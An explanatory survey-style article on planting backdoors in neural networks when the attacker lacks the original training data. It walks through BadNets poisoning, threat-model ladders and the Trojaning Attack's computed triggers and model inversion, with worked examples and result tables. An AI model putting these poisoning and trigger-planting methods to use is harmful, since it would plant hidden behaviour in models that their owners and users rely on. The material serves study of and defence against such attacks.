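# Backdoor attacks on neural networks without access to the original training data

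## Backdoors, triggers and how an attack is scored

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses on a face, or a particular word in a sentence. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. Training a network takes a lot of data and computing time, so many users take training data from strangers, pay another company to do the training, or download a finished model. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists all three as ways for an attacker to introduce a backdoor. The best-known early attack, BadNets (2017), assumed that the attacker had the original training data, the data from which the victim's model learns its task. Much of the later work concerns attackers who have only a small public dataset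 or no data at all.

### A classifier and its weights

Suppose a photo agency downloads a face-recognition model from a public repository to label its pictures of ten politicians. The model is a classifier. It takes an image, represented as a long list of pixel brightnesses, and returns one of a fixed list of classes, here the ten names. The network's layers successively multiply and add these numbers, using stored numbers called weights. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a standard formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With only three classes, logits of 4, 2 and 1 would become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the model would return the first name.

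Training sets the network's weights. The trainer shows the network labelled photographs and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right name a low probability. For each weight, the trainer's software calculates the slope, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight is 2.00, the slope is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the new value is 2.00 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95. Training repeats this process, called gradient descent, many times over all the weights.

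Fine-tuning is training that starts from the weights of a finished model. It needs far less data than training from scratch, and users often update only the last layers. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of VGG-Face, a published face-recognition model, to recognise 1,283 people.

The file the agency downloads contains millions of weights and no readable rules. In practice, the agency can judge the model only by testing it on photographs for which it already knows the correct answers, and an attacker who plants a backdoor exploits this limitation.

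### The backdoor and its trigger

Write f for the honest model, f′ for the altered one, T for the operation that puts the trigger into an image, and t for the target class, the answer the attacker wants. A perfect backdoor would satisfy two conditions:

f′(x) = y for every clean image x whose true class is y

f′(T(x)) = t for every image x

No real classifier meets the first condition, because all classifiers make some mistakes. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires that f′(x) = f(x) on clean inputs, so the altered model must reproduce the original model's errors as well as its correct answers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) requires only that the altered model reach the accuracy the user demands on a set of test images that the attacker never sees. A model can meet this weaker requirement while making quite different mistakes from the original.

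The simplest trigger is a patch. Three things describe it: a mask m, which is 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere; a pattern p, the picture on the patch; and a blend ratio α between 0 and 1. With ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel,

T(x) = (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ p

Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 and the pattern at that point is black, with brightness 0. At α = 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, giving 0. At α = 0.2 the result is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 0 = 160, a faint shadow. Outside the mask the pixel stays at 200. Chen and colleagues used a formula of this kind to add glasses to images of faces, so that the model would identify anyone wearing the right pair as the target. Their motivating example is a door camera that replaces staff badges, where the target class is an employee who may enter most rooms.

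### Two scores, and why both are needed

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. Suppose the agency has 1,000 test photographs, 100 of each politician, and one of the ten is the attacker's target. Three invented models might score like this:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
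|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 95% | 0.6% |
| Model that gives the target's name for every photograph | 10% | 100% |
| Backdoored model | 94% | 98% |

The honest and backdoored models differ by only one point in clean accuracy, well within the variation between two honest training runs, so clean accuracy alone would not reveal the backdoor. Ranking the models by attack success rate alone would put the useless model first, even though the agency would reject it after a minute's testing.

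The 0.6% in the first row counts only photographs of people other than the target. If the trigger is put on all 1,000 photographs, a model with no backdoor will still recognise, say, 95 of the target's own 100 pictures, and will mistake perhaps 5 of the others for the target. That is a "success rate" of 10% over all the photographs, but only 5 in 900, or 0.6%, over the photographs of other people. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, uses the second count. The definition in the survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) does not mention excluding the target's own examples, so success rates from different papers are not always comparable. The difference between the two counts is modest with ten classes but can be very large with two.

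Chen and colleagues add a stricter test, the success rate with a wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses. This rate should be low. If a wrong key works, the model has learned a broader trigger than the attacker intended, and other people might set it off by accident. The researchers also count a prediction as a match only when its probability exceeds 0.85, as a security system might.

### Adversarial examples and other kinds of poisoning

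Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both use a modified input to produce a wrong answer. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an untampered model gets it wrong. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and exploits errors the model already makes, which Gu and colleagues compare to bugs in non-malicious software. A backdoor attacker changes the model first and can then choose almost any trigger.

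The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an adversarial attack in which researchers printed eyeglass frames that made an unaltered face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Chen and colleagues point out that those researchers had to compute special frames for each wearer, whereas Chen and colleagues' own backdoor worked with ordinary glasses that different people could share. An adversarial attacker also usually has to query the model repeatedly, or compute its gradients, to find each alteration, while an attacker with a backdoor already in place only has to apply the trigger.

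The line between backdoors and adversarial examples is not perfectly sharp, because researchers have also found single patterns that fool an unaltered model on most images. Running the triggered images through the unaltered model f as well distinguishes the two cases. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, call a trigger neutral if it leaves the unaltered model's answer unchanged, as a checkerboard in the corner of a photograph normally does, and positive if it already pushes that model towards the target class. They deliberately use positive triggers, because the backdoor then has to change the model's behaviour less. For such attacks, the success rate alone overstates the backdoor's effect. If the backdoored model f′ sends 97% of triggered images to the target and f already sends 40% there, the change to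 the model accounts for 57 percentage points. The comparison with f matters whenever an attacker computes the trigger from the model instead of picking it freely.

Not all data poisoning plants a backdoor. Some attackers only want to make the model worse, which they can do by adding examples with wrong labels. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared this attack with a backdoor on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They tampered with 20% of 8,000 training images. Random wrong labels cut the accuracy of a simple classifier (logistic regression) from 90.05% to 83.00%. When they instead stamped a white 3 × 3 square on the chosen images and relabelled them all as the digit 0, accuracy on clean images was 89.80%, and 98.84% of stamped test images were classified as 0. An owner who tracks accuracy would notice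 the first attack but miss the second. Another kind of poisoning makes the model fail on a few inputs that the attacker has picked in advance. It needs no trigger, but the attacker cannot extend it to new inputs at will, as they could with a trigger such as a pair of glasses.

### BadNets

NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor poisoning attack. In their setting, a user outsources training by sending a trainer the training data and the network's design. The trainer returns the weights, and the user checks the network's accuracy on held-out test images. A dishonest trainer cannot add a separate trigger detector, because the user would notice the changed design, so the detector has to fit into the weights of the network the user asked for.

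The attacker copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies and relabels them with the target class. The attacker then adds them to the training set and trains as usual. In the agency's case, the copies might show nine different politicians, all wearing the same glasses and all labelled with the tenth politician's name. The faces have little else in common, so gradient descent lowers the loss on them by associating the glasses with that name. The untouched photographs stay in the training set, so the network still learns to identify the politicians correctly when the trigger is absent.

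In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored network on MNIST for each of the 90 pairs of true digit and target digit, using a single bright pixel in a corner of the image as the trigger. These networks misclassified between 0.45% and 0.67% of clean images, compared with 0.5% for a network without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered images were not classified as the target digit. MNIST made the attack easier because that corner is always dark in clean images, so no clean digit could set off the trigger.

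Gu and colleagues also tested the attack on road signs, a harder task. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note on a stop sign, and the target class was "speed limit". With each of three pictures, the networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. The team also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. They describe average clean accuracy as comparable to that of a network without the backdoor. This is fair for the yellow square, where the average fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, but generous for the picture of a bomb, where it fell to 87.1% and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Checking each class separately would have given a user reason to be suspicious, but average clean accuracy alone is weak evidence that the old behaviour is intact.

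They also tested whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning by the victim. They took the backdoored network for American traffic signs, kept its early layers and retrained the later ones on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network fine-tuned from a clean one. Part of the backdoor therefore survived, but it only lowered accuracy when the trigger was present, which is much less than letting the attacker choose the answer.

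A standard backdoor attack requires the original training data. The attacker stamps a trigger onto copies of some training images and trains on the rest to keep the model accurate on clean inputs. A trainer for hire has these images because the customer sends them, but someone who downloads a face-recognition model to alter it usually gets only the weights.

### Two demands on one set of weights

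The training images matter so much because a backdoor makes two demands on the same weights. Li, Jiang and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a sum to minimise. Leaving out a term for how noticeable the poisoned images are, it amounts to

(errors on clean inputs) + λ × (triggered inputs that miss the target class)

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about the second part. A toy network with one weight w shows the conflict. Let the loss on clean inputs be (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and the loss on triggered inputs (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. With λ = 1 the best compromise is w = 2, and each loss is 1. With λ = 3 it is w = 2.5: the triggered loss drops to 0.25 and the clean loss climbs to 2.25.

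Real networks have millions of weights, and largely different ones can handle classifying clean inputs and responding to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in some of their digit networks that seemed only to detect the trigger. The loss of clean accuracy can then be very small, though it does not vanish. As they raised the share of stamped images in the training set, the error on triggered digits fell and the error on clean digits rose. The loss also depends on the type of model. Khan and Abusaqer poisoned 20% of the training images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and clean accuracy fell by 3.3 points for a linear support vector machine and 0.1 points for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

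Without the clean photographs, an attacker can still minimise the second part of the sum, the triggered loss, because glasses can be added to any picture of a face. The first part, the clean loss, requires images like those the model will receive in use, together with their correct answers. In the toy network, an attacker who minimises only the triggered loss drives w to 3, and the clean loss rises from 0 to 4. Real networks similarly tend to lose old behaviour when further training leaves it out, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Li, Jiang and colleagues cite it to explain why retraining on clean data can gradually remove a backdoor. Retraining only on triggered images threatens the main task in the same way. An attacker without the original data therefore has to find a substitute for the clean photographs or change so few weights that the old behaviour is unlikely to change much.

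## What the attacker knows and what the attacker can change

In security research, a threat model states what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. It needs to list these separately, because an attack that requires little knowledge may require a lot of capability, or the reverse. For example, someone who downloads the photo agency's face-recognition model can read every weight but has none of the training photographs. A person who sells labelled photographs to the company that trains the model may influence what it learns without knowing anything about the network.

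The attacker may have the original data (here, the training photographs). Or they may know only the distribution, meaning the kind of source the photographs came from, well enough to collect new ones like them. They may also know the class labels (the ten names), the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) and the weights. An attacker with labelled photographs can learn the class names from them, and a usable model file normally includes the architecture. The attacker can't get the weights from the photographs, but can use the photographs to train a similar model, called a surrogate.

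The attacker's main capabilities are adding or altering training examples, changing the model's weights or architecture, and presenting inputs that carry the trigger. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives a slightly different list of six: control of the training data, the model, the test data and the source code, the ability to query the model, and "label limit". The last is a restriction, under which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. Researchers call attacks under this restriction clean-label attacks. NIST covers changes to the architecture separately and notes that they require access to the model's design or its training environment.

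Every backdoor attacker has to present inputs containing the trigger at some point, for example by wearing the glasses in front of the camera. NIST says that backdoor attacks also require control of training data. This is true of BadNets but not of attacks that alter a finished model, which NIST discusses under "model poisoning". Its example is the Trojaning Attack (2018), which derives a trigger from a trained network and then retrains the network on outside data. NIST's discussion of "backdoor poisoning" therefore leaves out most attacks that don't use the original data.

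### The ladder of data access

Suppose the agency's model learned from 5,000 press photographs of the ten politicians. An attacker on the top rung has all 5,000, like the dishonest trainer in BadNets, who has the full training set. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is also on this rung, but poisons only 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. To choose those 20, the attacker sorts all the images outside the target class into 20 groups and takes the most typical image from each. A low poisoning rate therefore does not imply that the attacker saw little data.

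An attacker with less access has only part of the original data, such as 500 of the photographs, or only those of one politician. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can poison some of the training images. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) mentions poisoning attacks, including one called Narcissus, that use only public data and examples of the target class.

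At the third level, the attacker has a small public sample from the same distribution as the training data, such as 50 other press photographs of the same ten people. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) places the earlier "handcrafted" backdoor at this level. In that attack, the attacker uses a set of clean samples to guide edits to the weights. The attack in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) also uses clean samples.

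At the fourth level, the attacker has only public data from another task, such as photographs of animals and furniture. In *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) retrain an already trained model on images like these.

At the lowest level of data access, the attacker has no data. Cao and colleagues work under this condition by editing a few weights directly. *DF-LoGiT* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does the same for vision transformers, image classifiers that split a picture into patches and relate each patch to all the others. The Trojaning Attack also starts without data, but its attacker uses model inversion to compute training inputs from the model. *DFB* (2023), a clean-label poisoning attack, is harder to place because its attacker has no training data but knows the target class.

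| Data the attacker holds | Attack | Can the attacker read the weights? | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the original data | BadNets | Yes | Weights, by training the model |
| All the original data | Yang and colleagues | No | Training examples |
| Part of the original data | Liu and colleagues, main version | No | Training examples |
| Target-class examples and public data | Narcissus | No | Training examples |
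| Sample from the same distribution | Handcrafted backdoor | Yes | Weights |
| Sample from the same distribution | Choudhary and colleagues | Yes | Weights |
| Public data from another task | Lv and colleagues | Yes | Weights |
| Public and synthetic data | Feng and colleagues, hardest setting | No | Training examples |
| No original data, but knows the target class | *DFB* | No | Training examples |
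| Only inputs computed from the model | Trojaning Attack | Yes | Weights |
| None | Cao and colleagues | Yes | Weights |
| None | Shen and colleagues | Yes | Weights |

### Trading data for access to the model

Most of the attacks in the lower half of the table require a finished model that the attacker can both read and change. The attacker needs low loss on both clean and triggered inputs, and someone else has already used the original data to make the finished model good at the main task. *Deep Learning Backdoors*, a survey by Li and colleagues, points out that adding a backdoor to a clean model by fine-tuning takes only a small set of clean data. In the toy network with one weight, an attacker who downloads the model starts at w = 1, where the clean loss is already 0, and has to lower the loss on triggered inputs without moving w far from 1.

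Liu and colleagues consider two attackers. The main one poisons training images and knows nothing about the model. The second targets very large models, whose training data an attacker may be unable to reach. This attacker downloads the published model, fine-tunes it on a limited number of poisoned images and publishes the result.

*DFB* and the hardest setting of Feng and colleagues are exceptions, since their attackers have neither the original data nor the weights. They need neither because the victim trains the model. The attacker supplies only the poisoned examples, and the victim's own clean examples keep the clean loss low. However, the attacker does not control the result, including the architecture and the length of training.

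Another exception is an attack on the training code. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who hides an extra loss in a software library, and the library makes the poisoned examples while the victim trains. This attacker never sees the data or the weights, but has to get the altered code into a library that the victim uses.

Federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending weight updates to a server, falls in between. Cao and colleagues cite an attack called FakeBA, in which fake participants with no real data send such updates. These participants can influence the shared weights but cannot simply overwrite them.

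The downloader can change the weights only in their own copy of the agency's model, not in the copy the agency is running. These threat models therefore also assume that the victim will install the altered copy. Lv and colleagues give the example of a dishonest insider at a model marketplace.

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) appears to be a counterexample to this trade-off. The attacker has no access to the training data or the weights, and can only send images to a deployed classifier and read its answers. A search program looks for changes to the images that make those answers useful for a second task. Cerreta and Costa used a digit classifier this way to recognise a letter, and a filter for sexual images to sort faces by demographic group. They call this a backdoor, but the attack doesn't change the model, so it doesn't meet the definition of a backdoor as a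 change from f to f′. The attacker is also limited to distinctions the classifier already makes, and cannot choose an arbitrary trigger and target class.

### White, grey and black boxes

Many authors reduce the threat model to one of three labels. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Authors disagree about what "everything" includes, and some also classify attackers by what they can do.

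Sources differ on how to classify an attacker who has the weights but no data. Cao and colleagues write that this attacker has "white-box access" to the model. NIST calls the same attacker grey-box, because its definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data. Li and colleagues agree with NIST and list the Trojaning Attack as grey-box. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, use "grey-box" for anything that is neither white-box nor black-box, which would include this attacker.

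The opposite kind of attacker has all the data but knows nothing about the model. Yang and colleagues call this a black-box attacker. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reserves that term for attackers who also lack direct access to the training data, and classes an attacker who knows even a subset of it as grey-box.

Li and colleagues' black-box category includes an attack called Live Trojan, in which malicious software overwrites a model's weights in the memory of the victim's computer. The attacker needs to know the architecture and change the weights, which is unusually extensive access for a black-box attack. They justify the label by saying that the attacker can recover the architecture indirectly, from a snapshot of the victim's system. Their black-box section starts from the case of organisations that train on private data on their own premises, so they seem to use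 the label for attackers with no official access to the data or the training process.

Li and colleagues class Chen and colleagues' glasses attack as grey-box, a category they define by access to a small subset of the training data or to the learning algorithm. But they go on to describe an attacker who can add examples to the training data. When the trigger was a pattern such as glasses, 50 poisoned images were enough in a training set of 600,000. The classification confuses what the attacker can change with what the attacker knows, since being able to add images to a training set does not let the attacker see the rest of it.

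NIST's version is better because it defines the three boxes by knowledge alone and lists capabilities separately. Its grey box is still very broad, since it includes an attacker who knows the weights but not the data, one who knows the architecture but not the weights, and one who has data with the same distribution as the training data. The first could carry out Cao and colleagues' attack, but the third could not. Feng and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by holding capability fixed. Their attacker can only poison training data, and the labels describe how much that attacker knows about the victim's model and data. Even so, their "white-box" attacker cannot change any weights directly, while Cao and colleagues' attacker can change any of them.

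### What "data-free" means

Lv and colleagues take the term "data-free" from research on transferring knowledge between models, where it means having no access to the training or testing data. This definition allows substitute data, which their attacker has to find and use to retrain the model. Cao and colleagues allow no data of any kind, so their attacker needs only the model file. Each attack meets its own paper's definition, but Cao and colleagues put "data-free" in quotation marks when they discuss Lv and colleagues' attack.

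Shen and colleagues define "data-free" most strictly, ruling out training, validation, surrogate and synthetic data, as well as fine-tuning and changes to the architecture. The Trojaning Attack does not meet this definition because its attacker, who starts with only a model, generates data. Shen and colleagues also say that earlier attacks on vision transformers presented as data-free, such as *DBIA* (2021), needed surrogate or synthetic data. Yet they count the handcrafted backdoor as data-free, although Cao and colleagues say it requires clean samples from the training distribution.

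Other papers use "data-free" more loosely. The attack in *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) needs no training data, but it does involve fine-tuning the model to assign a chosen kind of "malicious data" to the target class. It also has no trigger, so it falls outside the usual definition of a backdoor. Feng and colleagues describe their hardest setting as data-free, although the attacker has public and synthetic data. They also mark BadNets as data-free in their comparison of ten attacks. BadNets needs the original training data, so the mark presumably means only that its trigger can be designed without any data. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) applies the term to a defender who checks a model without clean, backdoored or surrogate samples.

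To understand an attack described as working without the original training data, a reader also has to know whether the attacker may use unrelated real data, whether they may generate data, and whether they train the model at all.

### Hard cases

Choudhary and colleagues tested their attack on models trained on CIFAR-10 and two other public datasets, and Cao and colleagues also used benchmark datasets. Anyone can download the original data for these models, so the researchers imitate a private dataset by choosing not to use that data when they make the backdoor. They still need the benchmark's test images to report clean accuracy, and if they also used those scores to make design choices, the attack would no longer be strictly data-free. Research on defences also relies on benchmarks, and Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Data-free attacks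 are most useful where the data really are private, as with the patient records and financial transactions that Lv and colleagues mention.

**Sample images published with a model.** Developers sometimes release a few test images to show that a model works. These belong on the third rung, as a small sample from the same distribution. An attacker who uses them is not data-free even by Lv and colleagues' definition, which rules out access to testing data. Lv and colleagues argue that such images are generally too few for retraining, because the model overfits them or forgets its main task. They are also too few to check the result reliably. Suppose the agency's model came with ten photographs, and an attacker's changes cut its clean accuracy from 95% to 80%. The damaged model would still get all ten right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), so the attacker could miss the loss. An attacker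 with no data cannot run even this test and has to rely on an argument that the changes do not reduce clean accuracy.

**An attacker who knows only the class names.** Class names are useful if the attacker can use them to find examples. Given the names of ten politicians, anyone can collect hundreds of photographs in an afternoon as a partial substitute for the training data, but a name such as "customer 4711" doesn't help find any pictures. *DFB* depends on knowing what the target class looks like, because a clean-label attacker cannot relabel pictures and the poisoned examples have to pass as members of that class. An attacker who edits weights needs less. Cao and colleagues' method raises the score of one chosen output, and it would work even if the attacker didn't know whose name that output stood for. The attacker would need the name only to choose a useful target.

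**An attacker who knows the training distribution.** Choudhary and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training distribution and the architecture and can change any weight. Someone who literally knows the distribution can draw unlimited new examples from it, which for most purposes is as good as having the original data. The procedure requires less than this. It uses a set of clean images to compute the trigger, while the changes to the weights are largely random numbers drawn around a hidden direction. It therefore belongs on the third rung and is not data-free in any of the senses above.

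The assumption makes more sense because Choudhary and colleagues wanted to prove that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, given a standard conjecture about which problems are hard to compute. They strengthen this result by letting the defender read all the weights, sample from the same distribution and know the general method of attack. Giving the attacker more weakens it, and the proof does not show that someone without clean samples could build the same backdoor.

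## Rebuilding training data from the model itself

An attacker who downloads the photo agency's model without any of its photographs can still collect pictures of other people, stamp a trigger on them and continue training the model. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) started with this approach in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, but the backdoor mostly failed on people in the original training data. They then computed replacement images from the model itself. This was the first full attack to start from little more than a finished model.

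### Why fine-tuning on other faces failed

Liu and colleagues worked on VGG-Face, which recognises 2,622 people. They stamped the trigger on pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection that shares no people with the original data. They then fine-tuned the model on these pictures using incremental learning, which adds a new skill while trying to preserve the old ones. The model's accuracy on unstamped images from its original dataset fell from 78.0% to 73.5%. It assigned 99% of the stamped public faces to the target class, but only 36% of the stamped faces from the original dataset.

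This may be because the model is less confident about people who were not in its training data. In a demonstration, the unaltered VGG-Face recognised Abigail Breslin, who was in the data, with a probability of 0.99. Its best guesses for two celebrities who were not in the data had probabilities of only 0.33 and 0.05, so a weak trigger could easily change them.

Suppose fine-tuning lets the trigger add 6 to the target's logit on any face. A stranger's face might give the target a logit of 2 and no other name more than 3, so adding the trigger raises the target to 8 and the model predicts it. A picture of one of the agency's ten politicians might give that politician's own name a logit of 12, so a logit of 8 for the target would not be enough. A stronger trigger effect would require larger changes to the weights, and the attacker has no clean pictures of the politicians to keep those changes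 from damaging the main task. Liu and colleagues give essentially the same explanation, that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and the original values outweigh the changes.

An attacker who could test only on public faces would see the 99% and conclude that the attack had worked. Which figure applies depends on whether the person carrying the trigger is in the training data. At a door camera like the one Chen and colleagues describe, an intruder from outside the company is not in the training data, so the 99% applies. The 36% applies to an employee who wants to enter a colleague's rooms, and to the photo agency, whose pictures show the politicians in the training data.

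Liu and colleagues tried two other approaches in which the attacker had a small part of the original data. In one, they trained models with and without the trigger on growing subsets of that data and extrapolated how the weights would change with the full dataset. The most balanced version reached 64% clean accuracy and a 68% attack success rate. In the other, they took an arbitrary trigger, looked for the parts of the network that responded to it, and strengthened their connections to the output. This reached 65% clean accuracy and a 64% attack success rate. Many parts of the network responded weakly to the trigger but none responded strongly, so for the final attack they chose a part of the network first and computed a trigger to suit it.

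### Computing a trigger for one neuron

A neuron is one unit in a layer. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. This sum, after a simple adjustment, is the neuron's activation. Liu and colleagues look for a neuron that the input can easily influence, so they choose the one whose incoming weights have the largest total, ignoring minus signs. A neuron with weights of 0.9, −1.1 and 0.6 has a total of 2.6, while one with weights of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 has a total of 0.4.

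The attacker decides on the trigger's shape and position, and gradient descent fills in its colours. The weights stay fixed at this stage and only the pixels change. The cost to minimise is

(v − a(x))²

where a(x) is the chosen neuron's activation on input x and v is the high activation that the attacker wants. If the attacker uses several neurons, their costs are added together. Pixels outside the trigger stay at 0. Suppose the trigger is a single pixel p, the activation is 2p and the attacker wants 10. At p = 1 the activation is 2, the cost is 64 and the slope is −32. With a step size of 0.1, p moves to 4.2, which raises the activation to 8.4 and cuts the cost to 2.56. In VGG-Face, the finished trigger raised the chosen neuron's activation from 0 to 107.06.

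A trigger that strongly activates a neuron lets the attacker change the model less. Suppose the trigger has to add 10 to the target's logit. If it is computed to give one neuron an activation of 100, the attacker only has to raise the weight from that neuron to the target by 0.1. An ordinary logo might add 0.1 to the activations of 100 neurons, so the attacker would have to raise 100 weights by 1 each. A clean face that gives each of these neurons an activation of 1 would then raise the target's logit by 0.1 with the computed trigger's weights but by 100 with the logo's, which would ruin the model's performance on its main task.

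### One image for each class

The attacker still needs clean inputs to preserve the main task, and Liu and colleagues obtain them by model inversion, which means computing an input that makes a trained model give a chosen output. For each person the cost is

(1 − P(x))²

where P(x) is the model's output for that person's name, which is 1 when the model is certain. Gradient descent again changes the pixels and leaves the weights alone. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, the output rises from 0.1 to 1.0. For faces, they start from the average of many public face photographs, because a random image would leave more to search. The face attack therefore uses some public data, but only to make this starting image.

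Gradient descent on pixels produces speckled images with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. A model retrained on them might learn the speckles as features of the person. After each step, Liu and colleagues therefore smooth the image x into a new image y that minimises

E(x, y) + λV(y)

E is half the sum of the squared differences between x and y, so it keeps y close to x. V measures the differences between neighbouring pixels in y, and λ sets how much weight smoothness gets. For a row of three pixels with brightnesses 100, 160 and 100, V is 60 + 60 = 120. Smoothing them to 110, 130 and 110 cuts V to 40 and raises E from 0 to ½(100 + 900 + 100) = 550. With λ = 10, the total E + λV falls from 1,200 to 950, so the smoother row is better.

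In a test on VGG-Face, clean accuracy was 71.4% with smoothing and 69.7% without it, a difference of 1.7 points, although the paper's text gives 2.7. The attack's success rate on original faces was 98.5% with smoothing and 98.9% without. Smoothing therefore helps preserve clean accuracy and has little effect on the backdoor.

Most of the finished images look nothing like the person the model identifies them as. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey, defines model inversion as an attack on privacy whose results should closely resemble the private data, so these images would not count as a success by that definition. A backdoor attacker aims only to preserve the model's answers during retraining. Wang and colleagues, whose trigger-free attack can also use inverted images, likewise found that the images worked for retraining without resembling the originals.

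More recent work on privacy helps to explain this. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 27 combinations of inversion method, model and data. Researchers usually count a computed face as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, identifies it as the right person. In one combination, 95.85% of the faces passed this test, but a multimodal language model that compared them with real photographs of the person accepted only 34.46%. For another attack, the second classifier identified 89.04% of the computed faces that did not look like the person as that person. When ordinary photographs of strangers were paired with names at random, it matched only 0.94% to the assigned name. The computed faces evidently contain patterns that different models learn from the same photographs, even though people cannot see the likeness.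 Ho and colleagues studied newer inversion methods than the one Liu and colleagues used, so their results support the 2018 attack only indirectly.

### Retraining the later layers

Each computed image goes into the new training set twice, once clean and labeled with that person's name, and once stamped with the trigger and labeled with the target's name. For the agency's model, the set would contain ten clean images and ten stamped ones. Liu and colleagues retrain only the layers after the chosen neuron, which saves time and leaves the neuron's response to the trigger intact.

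Retraining strengthens the connection from the chosen neuron to the target and weakens other connections to the target to compensate. Suppose the target's logit starts as 0 × s + 1 × u, where s is the chosen neuron's activation and u stands for everything else. A clean picture of a politician gives s = 5 and u = 4, so the logit is 4. Retraining changes the two weights to 0.2 and 0.75, which keeps the clean logit at 0.2 × 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 4. With the trigger, s rises to 100 and the logit becomes 20 + 3 = 23, well above the earlier logit of 12 for the politician's own name. Training on the clean computed images pushes the second weight down. Without them, the clean logit would have risen to 5, and with thousands of weights changing at once, such errors could soon add up and make the network name people wrongly.

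### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues attacked four classifiers and a model that steers a simulated car. The speech model recognises spoken numbers, the age model sorts faces into age ranges, and the sentence model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The "outside inputs" in the table come from similar datasets that the original developers did not use.

| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success on original inputs | Success on outside inputs |
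|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 99.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence attitude | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |

The paper attributes the lower accuracies to the unaltered models, but its other results show that they belong to the altered ones. The face model's accuracy fell by 2.6 points, too little for a user with only 100 labelled photographs to notice reliably.

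The 90.8% success rate for sentences is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues do not mention excluding sentences that were already in the target class, "positive". If half the original sentences were positive and all of them stayed positive, the trigger worked on about 82% of the negative ones.

For the driving model, the trigger was a roadside billboard, and the retraining trained the model to steer slightly right when the billboard was in view. Steering error, the sum of squared differences from the correct wheel angle, stayed at 0.018 on the ordinary road but was 0.393 when the billboard was visible, and the car left the track in the simulator.

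Liu and colleagues also report that some altered models were more accurate than the originals, but they retrained these models on the same dataset they used to measure accuracy. The face model's clean accuracy rose to 79.6% this way, while its success rate on original faces was only 67.2%. An attacker who can do this already has the original data, or at least the data the victim will test on, so the result does not show what a data-free attack can achieve.

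### What tests on public faces miss

Liu and colleagues tested several versions of the attack on VGG-Face. The trigger's size, transparency and shape also varied between experiments, which partly explains why similar versions had different success rates. The fairest comparisons are therefore between rows with the same settings.

| Version of the attack | Clean accuracy | Success on original faces | Success on outside faces |
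|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on stamped public faces | 73.5% | 36% | 99% |
| Trigger for a randomly chosen neuron | 57.3% | 47.4% | 99.7% |
| Trigger for a well-connected neuron, same settings | 71.7% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Trigger for the target's output neuron | 78.0% | 18.7% | 39.7% |
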